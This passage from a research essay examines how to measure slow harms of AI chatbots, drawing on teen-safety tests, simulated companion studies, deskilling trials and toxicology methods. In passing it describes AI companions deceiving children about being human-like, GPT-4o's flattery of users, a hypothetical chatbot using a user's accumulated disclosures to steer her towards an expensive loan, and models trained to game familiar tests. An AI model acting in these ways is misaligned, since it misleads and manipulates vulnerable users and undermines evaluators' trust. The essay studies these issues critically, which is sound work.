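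The missing alerts may have another explanation. OpenAI told the institute that notifications start only three hours after a parent links the accounts, and some, but not all, of the test accounts were still within that period. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI also mentioned a possible technical fault. An OpenAI employee reviews each flagged conversation before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. An alert sent within that hour could therefore still arrive after a short test session had ended.

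Four alerts are too few to separate these explanations. A clearer test would be to send the same messages from accounts that are one day, one week and one month old, then wait several days. Half of the older accounts could have a history of sensitive conversations and the other half a history of homework, to separate the effect of an account's age from the effect of its content.

The result from new accounts still matters, because a teenager may open an account during a crisis and mention suicide in the first message. A safeguard that needs weeks of history would not protect that user. Evaluators therefore need to report how old their test accounts are, since the same product may protect old and new users differently.

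OpenAI's system for estimating age may also depend on an account's history. It considers how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they talk about. The institute registered test accounts as adults, then told ChatGPT in conversation that the user was 13. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version over many days of testing. Either the system needed more history or it did not work for these accounts, and a longer test could help show which.

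Short tests worked better for behaviour visible in a single reply. The institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline number for 23% of those 201 prompts, down from 33% for the older version of ChatGPT.

### Thirty simulated days with an AI companion

Researchers can also simulate a long relationship. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as companions for children and young adults. Language models played all the users, who ranged across four age groups, from 3–6 to 19–29, and had low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability.

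On each simulated day, a program created three possible scenes and chose one. The simulated user then exchanged up to seven messages with the companion. Afterwards, another model adjusted scores for the user's state, such as separation anxiety, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program also saved a summary of the day and supplied the three most relevant summaries at the start of the next day.

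GPT-4.1 scored the companion's behaviour each day from 0 (dangerous or deceptive) to 4 (safe and helpful for the user's development). If a small child asked whether the companion was hungry, it would score 1 for claiming to have enjoyed a hamburger and 3 for gently explaining that it is a robot and runs on electricity. Three experts rescored 100 episodes without seeing GPT-4.1's scores. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

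The study tested each of the six models on 24 risks, six for each age group, with users at three levels of vulnerability. That made 432 trials, or 12,960 simulated days. Shen and colleagues concluded that short tests overestimate safety, and that the estimate becomes stable only after about 20 simulated days, or 140 exchanges. A computer could probably run those 20 days in a few hours, so if the conclusion is right, developers could easily run such tests before release.

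Their main evidence is the share of trials that stay at or above their starting level. A trial counts on day t if

average score for days 1 to t ≥ score on day 1

The share of trials that count is 100% on day 1 by definition. By day 30, it had fallen to between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o. About half the companions seem to have become less safe.

### How a steady model can appear to deteriorate

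The share can fall just as far for a model that never changes. Suppose a model scores 4 on 70% of days and 3 on the rest, at random, throughout the month. In 30% of trials, the first score is 3. The average in these trials can never fall below 3, so they always count. In the other 70%, the first score is 4, and a single 3 on any later day brings the average below 4 for good. The expected share is therefore

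0.3 + 0.7ᵗ

A safer model that scores 4 on 95% of days has an expected share of 0.05 + 0.95ᵗ. The table compares the two.

| Day | Steady model with 70% fours | Steady model with 95% fours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 47% | 82% |
| 10 | 33% | 65% |
| 20 | 30% | 41% |
| 30 | 30% | 26% |

Neither model deteriorates. Both curves fall because the measure compares an average with a single first score, and a trial that happens to start with a 4 has no room to improve.

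The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-5 was the safest model overall, but only 43.1% of its trials stayed at or above their first score, the second-lowest share. Users with low vulnerability received the safest replies, yet their curve fell more gradually than the others and ended lowest. Shen and colleagues took this to mean that risks for such users take longer to appear. The safer of the two invented models produces much the same pattern by chance.

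The figures for the six models imply that 203 of the 432 trials (47%) stayed at or above their first score. If daily scores varied randomly and symmetrically around a steady average, with no ties, we would expect 50%. Real scores have ties and a maximum, so the 47% doesn't prove that the models were steady, but it is only weak evidence that they got worse.

The claim about 20 days has the same weakness. Shen and colleagues based it partly on the share falling by only 1.39 percentage points after day 20. For the steady model with 70% fours, the share falls by less than 0.1 points after day 20, even though that model has no delayed risk.

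The measure could also miss a decline after that point. Suppose a trial scores 3 on day 1, averages 3.5 over the first 20 days, and then scores 2 on each of the last ten. Its average over all 30 days would be 3, so it would count as having kept its starting level.

The main text of the paper does not address this objection. It does not compare the results with those of a model whose behavior stays steady or give an average score for each day, and the researchers ran each combination of model, risk and user only once. A change in the average daily score across all trials, for example between days 1 to 5 and days 26 to 30, would be much better evidence.

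Even a fall in that average could have two causes. The companion might handle the same situation worse after a month of history, or the simulated user might have become needier and harder to answer well. Rerunning the last days with the same messages but without the saved summaries would help show whether the history mattered.

When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge also looks for earlier replies that may have led to the problem and takes a point off the days when they occurred. This could reveal a reply that seemed harmless at the time, such as going along with a child's hostile remark. But a longer simulation gives the judge more opportunities to lower the early scores, so comparisons between short and long tests should use the scores from before these deductions.

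The simulation still lets evaluators examine a companion over a month of conversations, including ones that would be unethical to stage with real children. Its average scores can identify weak areas even if the claim about deterioration is wrong. Across the six models, the lowest average was for encouraging young adults' independence, at about 1.9 out of 4. But a language model scored the simulated user's separation anxiety after reading a conversation, so the score can't show whether a real child would become more anxious.

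## Harms that build up in the user over months

A model can give the same kind of help every day while the person using it changes. A translator who uses a model instead of looking up difficult words may slowly lose the ability to judge them, even if every translation the model gives her is correct. No test of the model alone can reveal this, however long the test lasts. Most of the evidence on such changes concerns skills, which are easier to test than friendships or beliefs.

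### Latency, accumulation and reversibility

The loss of a skill can seem to start later than it does, because using the tool hides it. The trainee bookkeeper who relied on a model for a year discovered the gap in her knowledge only when the service went down, but a test in the third month might have found it.

A cumulative harm may be too small to detect at first. If a skill declined by 2% a month after someone stopped practising it, the loss would be about 6% after three months, which a small study could easily miss, and about 22% after a year.

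A harm is *reversible* if it goes away once the exposure stops. A doctor who has relied on software for a few months may regain their skills within days of working without it. A student who relied on software and never learned algebra would still have to learn it from the beginning, possibly too late for an important exam.

### Testing people without the tool

Suppose an editor finds 90 of 100 errors alone and 97 with a model's help. A year later, she still finds 97 with the model but only 80 alone. Her employer sees the same quality of work throughout. To detect the decline, someone has to test her again without the model. They also need to test similar editors who never used it, because people gain and lose skills for other reasons.

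The timing of the test matters too. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a diary study in which office workers and students went without language models for four days. They found it frustrating, and some abandoned tasks or postponed them until they could use a model again. A poor result on the first day without a model may therefore reflect reluctance more than lost skill.

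People can quickly become reluctant to work without AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports randomised trials on arithmetic and reading in which some participants had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it. They then did worse and gave up more often than participants who had never had help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the drop in performance at about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so most of the drop probably came from lower effort. A second test a few days later would show whether the drop lasts.

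### One model, two mathematics tutors

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

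The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes used their notes and textbook. Classes with "GPT Base" also had a chat window in which GPT-4 helped them solve the problem. Classes with "GPT Tutor" had the same window and model, but the researchers gave the model the correct solution and common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints without revealing the full answer.

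The table adds the estimated effects to the control group's average scores.

| | Practice, with any help provided | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% (95% interval, about 3% to 30%). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no clear difference to exam scores. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with the same main figures.

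Students with GPT Base mostly asked it for the answer. When the researchers did the same, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues think the students were copying answers, because students who had studied the faulty reasoning would probably have repeated it in the exam. The trial can't separate the effect of giving hints from the effect of supplying correct solutions, because GPT Tutor did both.

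A mathematics test of GPT-4 would not have distinguished the two tutors, since both used that model. An evaluator could have counted how often each finished product revealed the answer, but only an exam showed how much this mattered. Practice scores would have been a poor guide, because students scored much higher in practice with GPT Base than with the textbook. Students' opinions were no better a guide, since those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

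The exam came at the end of the same session, so this harm appeared almost immediately. A developer could find it with a few weeks of classroom trials. Four sessions can't show whether it builds up over years of schooling.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. All had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI.

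The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, but all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

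Participants received a fixed fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study the Trio library. An engineer who expects to use it for years might behave differently. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and nobody checked whether the group with AI caught up after another week of work.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who were already skilled at colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others.

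The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with colonoscopies done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

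The study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes that winter could explain some or all of the 6-point drop in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

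Chance may also have contributed. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would tend to happen if it had been unusually high there that autumn by chance.

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the autumn, which adds to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefits of such software by comparing it with doctors who have already become worse at working without it. But the winter patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

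*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified this study as the only direct evidence on deskilling. The study is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss of skill is.

### Norwegian doctors after the software was gone

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened after doctors stopped using it. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

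| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary. Someone used to seeing a box around each growth might look less carefully on days without the boxes, then start looking carefully again once they are permanently removed.

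Data from the Norwegian study can't test this explanation, because the doctors did no unaided examinations during the AI phase. They may have lost some skill and regained it, or lost none. The experienced doctors found no more with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

The results also don't rule out a lasting loss. The experienced doctors started with a detection rate of 28.3%, and the 95% interval is compatible with a rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase. The analysis included only doctors who took part in all three phases.

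Early training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with detection software did better in later independent work than doctors who had trained without it. The study had only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

### Longer studies and weaker comparisons

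The studies that cover the longest periods are not randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that uses 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and they did worse in later entrance exams. This resembles the GPT Base result, which covered a much shorter period. But if students who were starting to struggle were more likely to adopt AI, their exam scores might have fallen anyway.

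*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a commercial mathematics platform for the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It relies on differences in how easily students could use AI on a problem and in whether someone was supervising them. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The records may not follow the same students for the whole period.

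| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI | Control group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and reading | 10–15 minutes | same session | randomised |
| Programming with Trio | up to 35 minutes | same session | randomised |
| Mathematics in Turkey | practice in four sessions | end of each session | randomised |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | about three months | days without AI | none |
| Colonoscopy in Norway | usually about 100 examinations or more | after AI was removed | none |
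| Schools in China | up to 30 months | school and entrance exams | not randomised |

Several trials found no harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had practised with AI averaged 0.62 on a later test without it, and people who had practised alone averaged 0.65. The difference was not statistically significant. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the gains from AI carried over to follow-up questions answered without it. Those questions came immediately after the task, and the paper does not claim that participants gained a lasting skill.

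*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises a supervised trial that Contractor and Reyes ran with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. A week is short, but in most of the trials that found harm, participants were tested sooner than that.

*Beyond Access* (2026) followed undergraduates through part of a statistics course to a final exam without AI. Students who had used a model with guidance scored about 14 points higher than both those who had used one without restrictions and those who had not used one. The last two groups scored about the same, so unrestricted use did not visibly lower scores. But the groups were small, and the advantage of guided use over no AI could be anywhere from −3 to 31 points.

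AI can also support a human tutor. *Research Notes*, from Stanford, describes a trial in which students who worked with LearnLM, supervised by human tutors, later solved 66% of problems on harder topics, compared with 61% for students with human tutors alone. In another trial, from March to May 2024, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 primary school pupils to tutors with or without an AI assistant. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic.

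*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found that the length of the intervention made no significant difference to the effect. Such an analysis can only compare the lengths that researchers have tried, so it can't rule out a harm that appears after several years.

### Harms without long trials

The large trials of attachment and companionship lasted about four weeks, and the 21-day comparison with word games included a follow-up four weeks later. These studies were too short to show whether someone has fewer friends after a year, trusts their own judgement less, or has become fixed in a false belief. No randomised trial seems to have followed office workers for a year and then tested them without AI.

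In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that single-session tests miss harms that build up over time, including regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance. They cite press reports in which families describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Such reports show that some heavy users became seriously unwell, but not how often this happens or how much the model contributed. Anderson and colleagues also cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve, which is disappointing but not evidence of harm.

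Long trials are difficult partly because participants drop out. The trial by Kirk and colleagues lost about 10% of its participants in four weeks. At that rate, about a quarter would remain after a year, though dropout often slows over time. The remaining group will also give a misleading result if people who become dependent on a model are more or less likely to stay than other participants.

It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, the figure was still 25%. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing platforms and recording participants' screens, which would be hard to do for a year.

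If AI lowers unaided skill by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 30% of the control group secretly used AI as much as the other group, the measured difference would shrink to 0.14 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 800 people in each group.

### Whether early behaviour predicts later loss

Researchers could avoid some of these long trials if a measure taken in the first week of use reliably predicted a later loss of skill. Possible measures include how much effort people make, how often they check the model's answers, and how often they *offload* a task, meaning they give it to the model instead of thinking it through themselves.

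Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
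| Began with questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. How people used the assistant was closely related to how much they learned. But participants chose how to use it, and better programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts. The groups are also very small.

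Time spent would have been a bad early measure, because the slowest group, four people who had the AI check their code, learned least. The number of messages is no better. This group sent many messages, but students in the Turkish school sent more messages to GPT Tutor, which did no clear harm, than to GPT Base, which did. An early measure has to record whether people work something out for themselves.

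*Designing Against Deskilling* provides stronger evidence because the researchers got some participants to offload fewer answers to the model. They did this with *metacognitive feedback*, which prompts people to think about how they are learning. These participants later scored higher without the model. A reward for effort changed neither offloading nor later scores. Both results fit the idea that offloading reduces learning, although the feedback might have improved learning in some other way and reduced offloading as a side effect.

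An early sign can also be a false alarm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT monitored their own work less, but they gained about as much knowledge as the others.

All of this evidence links behaviour to tests taken soon afterwards. To find out whether offloading in the first week predicts a loss of skill after a year, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They would also need to test everyone at the start, since weaker workers may offload more and do worse later whatever tool they use.

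Even a strong correlation between early offloading and later skill loss among individual users would not be enough to choose between products. Suppose researchers randomly assign users to three versions of an assistant, and the groups offload 60%, 40% and 20% of their tasks in the first week. If their unaided scores fall by 12, 8 and 4 points over the year, first-week offloading is a useful measure for comparing the versions. If scores fall by 8 points in all three groups, a developer who reduced offloading would improve the measure without protecting anyone's skills. Testing everyone again after a month without AI would show how much of the loss was reversible.

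## Which toxicological methods carry over to AI models

Anyone who predicts the long-term harm of an AI model in the way toxicologists do for a chemical relies on an argument by analogy. It has five premises:

1. The thing tested is the thing people later use.
2. Short-term and long-term harms share a mechanism, or the long-term harm has an early sign.
3. Harm rises with dose.
4. Test subjects respond as users will.
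5. Past pairs of short and long studies show how far to extrapolate.

If all five premises were true of AI models, a developer could test a model for a few weeks, add a margin of safety and set a limit on its use. Some of toxicology's methods depend on all five, while others depend on only one or two.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

A chemical has a fixed structure, so a study of saccharin from the 1970s still applies to saccharin sold today. A chatbot can keep its name while the company changes its weights, standing instructions, memory and tools. By the time a one-year study ends, the version that participants used may no longer exist.

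Developers can partly solve this problem by saving an exact copy of a model, keeping it running for the people in a study while everyone else gets updates, and running the same short tests on both versions. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating well-being evaluations after every major update and publishing whether the model has become more inclined to agree with users. If the old and new versions behave alike, the long study's results probably apply to both. But the short tests must cover the behaviour that causes the harm, and evaluators may not know which behaviour that is.

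*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) also recommends that developers report the memory settings, instructions and objectives they tested. These can change how a model behaves from one session to the next even if its weights stay the same.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the same competition and incentives shape both AI systems and the measurements of them. A developer can train a model until it does well on a familiar test, which a manufacturer can't do with a chemical in a rat study. Secret tests and checks on real conversations make it harder to train a model for the test, but they help less when the developer also writes the tests and grades the results.

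### Early signs of slow harm

Many chemicals that cause cancer also damage genes, and laboratory tests can detect that damage quickly. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of an influential 1983 report known as the Red Book, describes such tests as valuable for screening chemicals. But it says a positive result is rarely, if ever, enough to conclude that a chemical causes cancer without a supporting animal study.

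Researchers have proposed several early signs of harm from chatbots. Anderson and colleagues list repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, disrupted sleep or work, and reliance on the model for ordinary decisions. Li, Jiang and Liu add narrowing recommendations and repeated use of a vulnerability the model has inferred. They present their signs as candidates that researchers still need to validate, and point out that false alarms matter as well as missed cases.

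A sign of attachment, such as returning to a product every evening, may only mean that someone finds it useful, for example to prepare for a language exam. Until long studies establish which signs predict harm, evaluators can use these signs to decide which products to study for longer, as toxicologists do with chemicals using tests for genetic damage. The absence of a sign would not be enough to declare a product safe.

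Evaluators can test some slow harms quickly. Suppose a woman mentions her employer to a chatbot in March, an illness in May and her debts in July. Each remark reveals little, but together they could help the chatbot push her towards an expensive loan. An evaluator can give the model all three remarks in one afternoon and observe its response. This works when the harm comes from information that accumulates in the model's notes. If it comes from the user slowly trusting the chatbot more, evaluators need to study real users over time.

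### Measuring harm at ordinary doses

Because toxicologists test animals at high doses, they must choose a curve to estimate the effect at the lower doses people receive. The Red Book shows five curves that all fit the same experiment on mice but give very different risks at low doses. Even a study of 24,000 animals was designed only to find the dose that caused 1% more tumours, but regulators often worry about smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

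That study also shows how hard it is to establish a safe dose. The number of bladder tumours rose with dose even at the lowest doses, but the data seemed to show a threshold until analysts plotted them on a finer scale.

Evaluators of AI models can't assume that the highest dose is the most harmful, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became most attached to a moderately friendly model. Evaluators may not need to extrapolate from high doses, because a popular chatbot has enough users for them to measure effects at ordinary doses.

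Suppose 5% of people normally become seriously depressed in a year, and a chatbot raises this to 5.1%. A trial would need about 750,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No rat study could be that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial of that size. The trial would also cause about 750 extra cases of depression, so being feasible doesn't make it acceptable.

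### Users who adapt and affect each other

Toxicologists assume that animals usually respond much as people do. The Red Book gives the most weight to findings that a chemical causes cancer consistently in both sexes and in several strains and species. AI evaluators can avoid extrapolating from animals by studying people directly. Li, Jiang and Liu accept using simulated users to explore how a model behaves, but argue that simulated distress or dependence is not evidence of the same outcome in people.

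Tests on human volunteers can still mislead, because an average close to zero can hide people who are doing badly. Li, Jiang and Liu describe a study that linked social media use to better moods in some adolescents and worse moods in others, and found little or no link in the rest.

Unlike a rat in a feeding study, a chatbot user can also change the dose in response to its effects. Suppose a new feature adds one hour a week to a person's use, and each extra hour leads to f extra hours the following week, perhaps because she sees her friends less. The weekly increase eventually reaches

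1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

With f = 0.5, the increase is 1.9 hours by the fourth week and settles at 2 hours. With f = 0.9, it is 3.4 hours by the fourth week and eventually reaches 10 hours. A four-week trial would show nearly all of the first increase but only about a third of the second, and a trial that fixed everyone's daily minutes would show neither.

Adaptation can also protect people. Users may learn to recognise flattery, warn each other about it or get bored. Researchers can allow for both possibilities by letting participants choose how much they use the product and following them until their use settles.

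Effects can also pass from one person to another. If a teenager spends her evenings with a chatbot, her best friend may become lonelier without ever using it. In a trial that randomly assigns individuals, the friend might be in the control group, where her loneliness would make the chatbot look less harmful even though the chatbot indirectly caused it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole schools, but this requires many more pupils. If results within a school had a correlation of 0.05, 40 schools of 100 pupils would provide about as much information as 670 independent pupils, using the same correction as for similar test conversations. Even this design would miss a change that spread across the whole country, such as a shift in whom people ask for advice.

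### The missing pairs of studies

AI developers have nothing like toxicology's paired studies of hundreds of chemicals. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's 60 comparisons of simulated and real conversations, which cover weeks instead of years and measure only the models' replies.

A rough calculation shows how many pairs a regulator would need. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that an uncertainty factor is large enough for at least 95% of future products. If it uses the largest ratio among n past products as the factor, it needs

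0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59. That is close to the 52 comparisons in Dourson and Stara's main collection, but each AI comparison would require following users for a long time. The products compared would also have to resemble future ones, and companies may have changed their models several times before the regulator has 59 results.

Researchers could keep their evidence useful for longer by linking behaviours to outcomes, such as flattery in the first week to dependence after a year. People probably change more slowly than software, so that link might hold for several generations of models, though it could weaken as users get used to chatbots.

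### Sorting the methods

The main numerical rules of toxicology depend on assumptions that have little or no support for AI models, but its methods for designing studies and organising evidence require much weaker assumptions.

| Method | What it needs | Use for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold factor for longer exposure | many pairs of short and long studies | not yet justified |
| Haber's rule | a measurable dose, and harm that adds up predictably over time | not justified |
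| No-effect level | harm that rises with dose | unsafe to assume |
| Red Book's four steps | a clearly defined harm | ready to use |
| Exposure assessment | records of who uses the product and how | ready to use |
| Mechanism-based early signs | a tested link to later harm | for deciding what to study |
| Recovery groups | a way to stop exposure | ready to use |
| Staged trials | limits on early access | ready to use |
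| Post-release monitoring | reliable measures and a comparison group | ready for some harms |

If a company found no harm at 60 minutes of chatbot use a day for four weeks and divided by ten, it would get a limit of six minutes a day. That limit would look scientific, but no evidence would support it. It might be far too strict for a translator and too lax for someone whose delusions the chatbot encourages.

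The Red Book's four steps help evaluators avoid such errors, because each step asks for different evidence. For a companion chatbot and loneliness, they would be:

- **Hazard identification.** Can talking to the chatbot make people lonelier?
- **Dose-response assessment.** How does the effect change with the amount of use and the chatbot's behaviour?
- **Exposure assessment.** Who uses it, how often, for how long and in what circumstances?
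- **Risk characterisation.** How many people are likely to become lonelier, and how uncertain is that estimate?

Most short tests in use today help with the first step, identifying hazards. A test can show that a model tells a user to stop seeing his friends, which is plainly a hazard, but it doesn't measure how many users will receive this advice or follow it.

Exposure assessment must cover the conditions of use as well as the average number of minutes. The Red Book gives the example of a solvent that people may use outdoors or in a small, poorly ventilated room, where they breathe in far more of it. An hour with a chatbot may likewise have a different effect on someone sitting with friends than on someone alone at three in the morning. Developers already have some of the necessary records. Yet *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025)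 reports that by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

### Recovery, stages and monitoring

In some animal studies, researchers keep a *recovery group* for several weeks after the last dose to see whether the damage heals. Researchers studying AI can test people again after a period without the product, much as Pedersen and colleagues measured colonoscopies that Norwegian doctors performed after they had stopped using AI. Researchers need to wait a few days before retesting so that they don't mistake the initial disruption of stopping for lasting harm.

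Drug companies also test new drugs in stages, usually starting with laboratory and animal tests, then giving the drug to a small number of people before running larger trials. This limits how many people are at risk while the company knows least about the drug. AI developers can do the same with volunteers and limited releases, provided each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear.

After a medicine is approved, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database helped officials recognise this side effect, and they issued a warning and changed the dosing recommendation for boys aged 12 to 17.

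A database of reported harms works best for harms that are sudden and unusual. If a boy has chest pain a few days after a vaccination, his doctor has reason to suspect the vaccine. Someone who loses touch with friends over a year has little reason to report a chatbot, and many people who don't use one also become lonely. Researchers can detect that kind of harm only by comparing users with similar people who don't use the product, or who use a different version.

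Weidinger and colleagues also want developers to use what they learn after release to improve earlier tests. For example, if monitoring shows that users often misunderstand a model's working code, evaluators could start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI is harder to evaluate than most products because it has many possible uses and can answer the same request differently each time.

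### How much evidence to require

OpenAI and other developers defend gradual release partly as a way to learn. Users try things that testers did not think of, and a company can fix problems while relatively few people are affected. There is good evidence for this. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed failures that its tests had missed.

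But a gradual release can move too fast to reveal slow harms. If a company adds users every two weeks for 20 weeks, even the first group will have used the model for less than five months by the end, so a harm that takes six months to appear would go unnoticed. The company would also need to measure such harms, since users may not complain about a change they can't see.

Li, Jiang and Liu propose that the evidence should match what a company claims for its product and the ways the product could plausibly cause harm. A tool for one isolated task would need less evidence than a chatbot that acts as a personal adviser for years. Developers could introduce easily reversible safeguards while they wait for stronger evidence. The proposal does not require proof that every possible harm is absent, and it is a sensible answer to the complaint that long studies are expensive and delay useful products.

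Companies choose their own claims, so one could describe its product as a general assistant and avoid the stricter studies, even if thousands of people use it for companionship. Regulators could prevent this by looking at how people use the product instead of how it is marketed, and requiring more evidence once a certain number of people rely on it for personal advice.

The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, apparently by Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, compares AI with PFAS. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals that spread into food packaging, water and people's blood. The essay argues that some AI harms will also accumulate from low doses, and that policymakers should learn from how regulators have handled chemicals and radiation.

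PFAS are a poor example of short tests failing. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and they later found links to birth defects and cancer. According to the essay, the company suppressed the evidence. Longer studies would have done little for the public if DuPont had hidden those too, so the case is a better argument for independent research and a duty to publish results.

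The essay describes several limits to its comparison. Developers keep releasing new models, and a small change can make a model much safer or more dangerous. The set of chemicals to regulate, by contrast, is reasonably finite, and the physics of radiation does not change. Restricting a system that produces text also raises free-expression questions that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

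Toxicology's most useful lesson for AI is the Red Book's distinction between estimating a harm and its uncertainty (*risk assessment*) and deciding what to do about it (*risk management*). The Red Book recommended this distinction after US agencies in the 1970s produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. Scientists might estimate that a chatbot makes one user in 200 seriously lonelier, but whether this is acceptable depends on the chatbot's benefits, the alternatives and people's values.

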